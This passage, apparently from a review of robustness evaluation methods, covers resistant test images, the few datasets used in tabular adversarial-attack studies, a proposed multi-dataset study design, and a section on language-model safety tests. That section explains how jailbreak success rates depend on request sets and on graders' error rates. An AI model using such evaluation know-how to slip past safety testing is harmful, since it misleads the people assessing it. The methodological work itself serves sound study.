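Resistant images can distort comparisons mainly when test sets are hand-picked. If a fifth of the test images were resistant, the accuracy of undefended VGG16 at ε = 0.01 would be about 11% instead of under 1%. Random selection makes this unlikely, since only 3.6% of the correctly classified Flickr images were resistant. Three random samples of 5,000 ImageNet images gave nearly the same accuracies under PGD. When two methods are tested on the same images, resistant images usually narrow the gap between them without changing their order.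 For example, if the methods score 40% and 30% on ordinary images and both classify every resistant image correctly, they score 70% and 65% on a test set that is half resistant images.

Datasets may also differ naturally in their share of resistant images. Images with smoother texture tended to be more resistant, and a simple program using only texture could tell resistant images from others with 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A dataset with many smooth images could therefore look easier to defend. Pestana and colleagues used only ordinary networks, so their list of resistant images may not apply to adversarially trained networks.

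### How narrow the evidence often is

Experiments support claims about a method only for the kinds of datasets they include. Xiong and colleagues found that most research on how data affect robustness examines properties that any data can have, but tests its conclusions only on images.

Studies of adversarial attacks on tabular data, such as loan applications or network traffic records, use few datasets. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies, of which 12 used one dataset, 22 used two, and 19 used three to six. They write that most experiments use a single dataset, but their own count contradicts this. The studies used 61 datasets in total, but 32 appeared in only one study, so few results are directly comparable.

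The review covers papers that introduce or apply attacks, so it doesn't show how many datasets are used in papers on robust training. A single dataset can also be the right choice, for example when a bank wants to test its own fraud detector.

Adding more tabular datasets to a study doesn't necessarily broaden the evidence, because each may need its own threat model. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one value but may change the right decision. An attacker can't change a date of birth, and a total debt must still equal the sum of its parts. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of the 53 studies considered whether the altered records were feasible, but only 6 considered whether the records kept their meaning.

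*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on four models across eleven tabular datasets. It measures how often each attack succeeds and how noticeable its changes are, for example how many values it alters and how unusual the new record looks. This comparison is broader than any in the review, although it covers attacks rather than training methods.

### Language models

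Safety tests of language models raise the same problem. Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and report how often it complies. The result depends on the requests and on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al., 2025) argues that small test sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable graders can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

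If a model really complies with a share $s$ of the requests, a grader reports on average

$$s(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-s)\,\text{FPR}$$

where the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful answers that the grader misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. Suppose model A complies with 20% of requests, and its grader has an FPR of 15% and an FNR of 5%. The reported rate is 31%. Model B complies with 28%, but its stricter grader has an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 20%, so its reported rate is 23%. Model B looks safer only because of the grader.

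Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares six automatic graders with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. The thesis reports each grader's agreement with the experts and its false positive and false negative rates. Readers need these figures to correct a reported success rate. The thesis also presents JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. A shared set makes results easier to compare, but with 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Models could also rank differently on another set of requests, just as training methods can rank differently on another image dataset.

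### A design for a study on several datasets

A study that compares robust training methods for images can avoid most of these problems in the following way.

1. Decide before training which claim to test and how large a difference would matter, for example one point of robust accuracy.
2. For a general claim, choose at least six datasets that differ in content, image size and number of classes. With fewer, name the datasets in the conclusion and don't generalise beyond them.
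3. Add at least one dataset variant, such as CIFAR-10 at saturation level 4. In Ding and colleagues' tests, that level raised robust accuracy a great deal but hardly changed clean accuracy under ordinary training. Stronger saturation would bring robust accuracy so close to clean accuracy that the comparison would mostly measure clean accuracy.
4. Give all methods the same network, training data, augmentation and weight averaging. Include standard adversarial training with the same improvements as the new method. Repeat part of the study with a second architecture.
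5. Give every method the same number of tuning trials on each dataset, using validation images from outside the test set. Choose the final version of each network with a stronger attack than 10-step PGD. Also test the CIFAR-10 settings unchanged on the other datasets, to find out how much each method depends on retuning.
6. Train each final setting at least five times. Attack all the networks over a range of ε, since the order of methods can reverse within it.
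7. Train the same network in the ordinary way on each dataset, so that readers can see how much clean accuracy each method costs.
8. For two methods, report the difference and its margin of error on every dataset, as well as the number of datasets on which each method leads. For a longer list of methods, add Kendall's τ and compare it with the τ between repeated runs on one dataset. Don't replace these results with an average over datasets, which could hide a reversal.

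The variant in step 3 helps explain why two methods swap ranks between datasets. If GAT beats N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 but loses on Tiny ImageNet, the cause could be the number of classes, the image size, the content or the network. If the order also reverses between CIFAR-10 and its saturated copy, with everything else the same, the change in pixel values is enough to reverse it. The variant shouldn't count as an independent dataset in step 2, because it contains the same pictures as CIFAR-10.

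A smaller version of this study is feasible on one graphics processor. It would compare LIET with averaged standard training on CIFAR-10, one CIFAR-10 variant, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Based on the training times in the FastAT Benchmark, five runs of each method on each dataset would take about 95 hours, and ten tuning trials of each method on each dataset would add about 190 hours. These estimates exclude the time needed to run attacks. With only three independent datasets and one variant, the study could support claims about those datasets but not about the methods in general.
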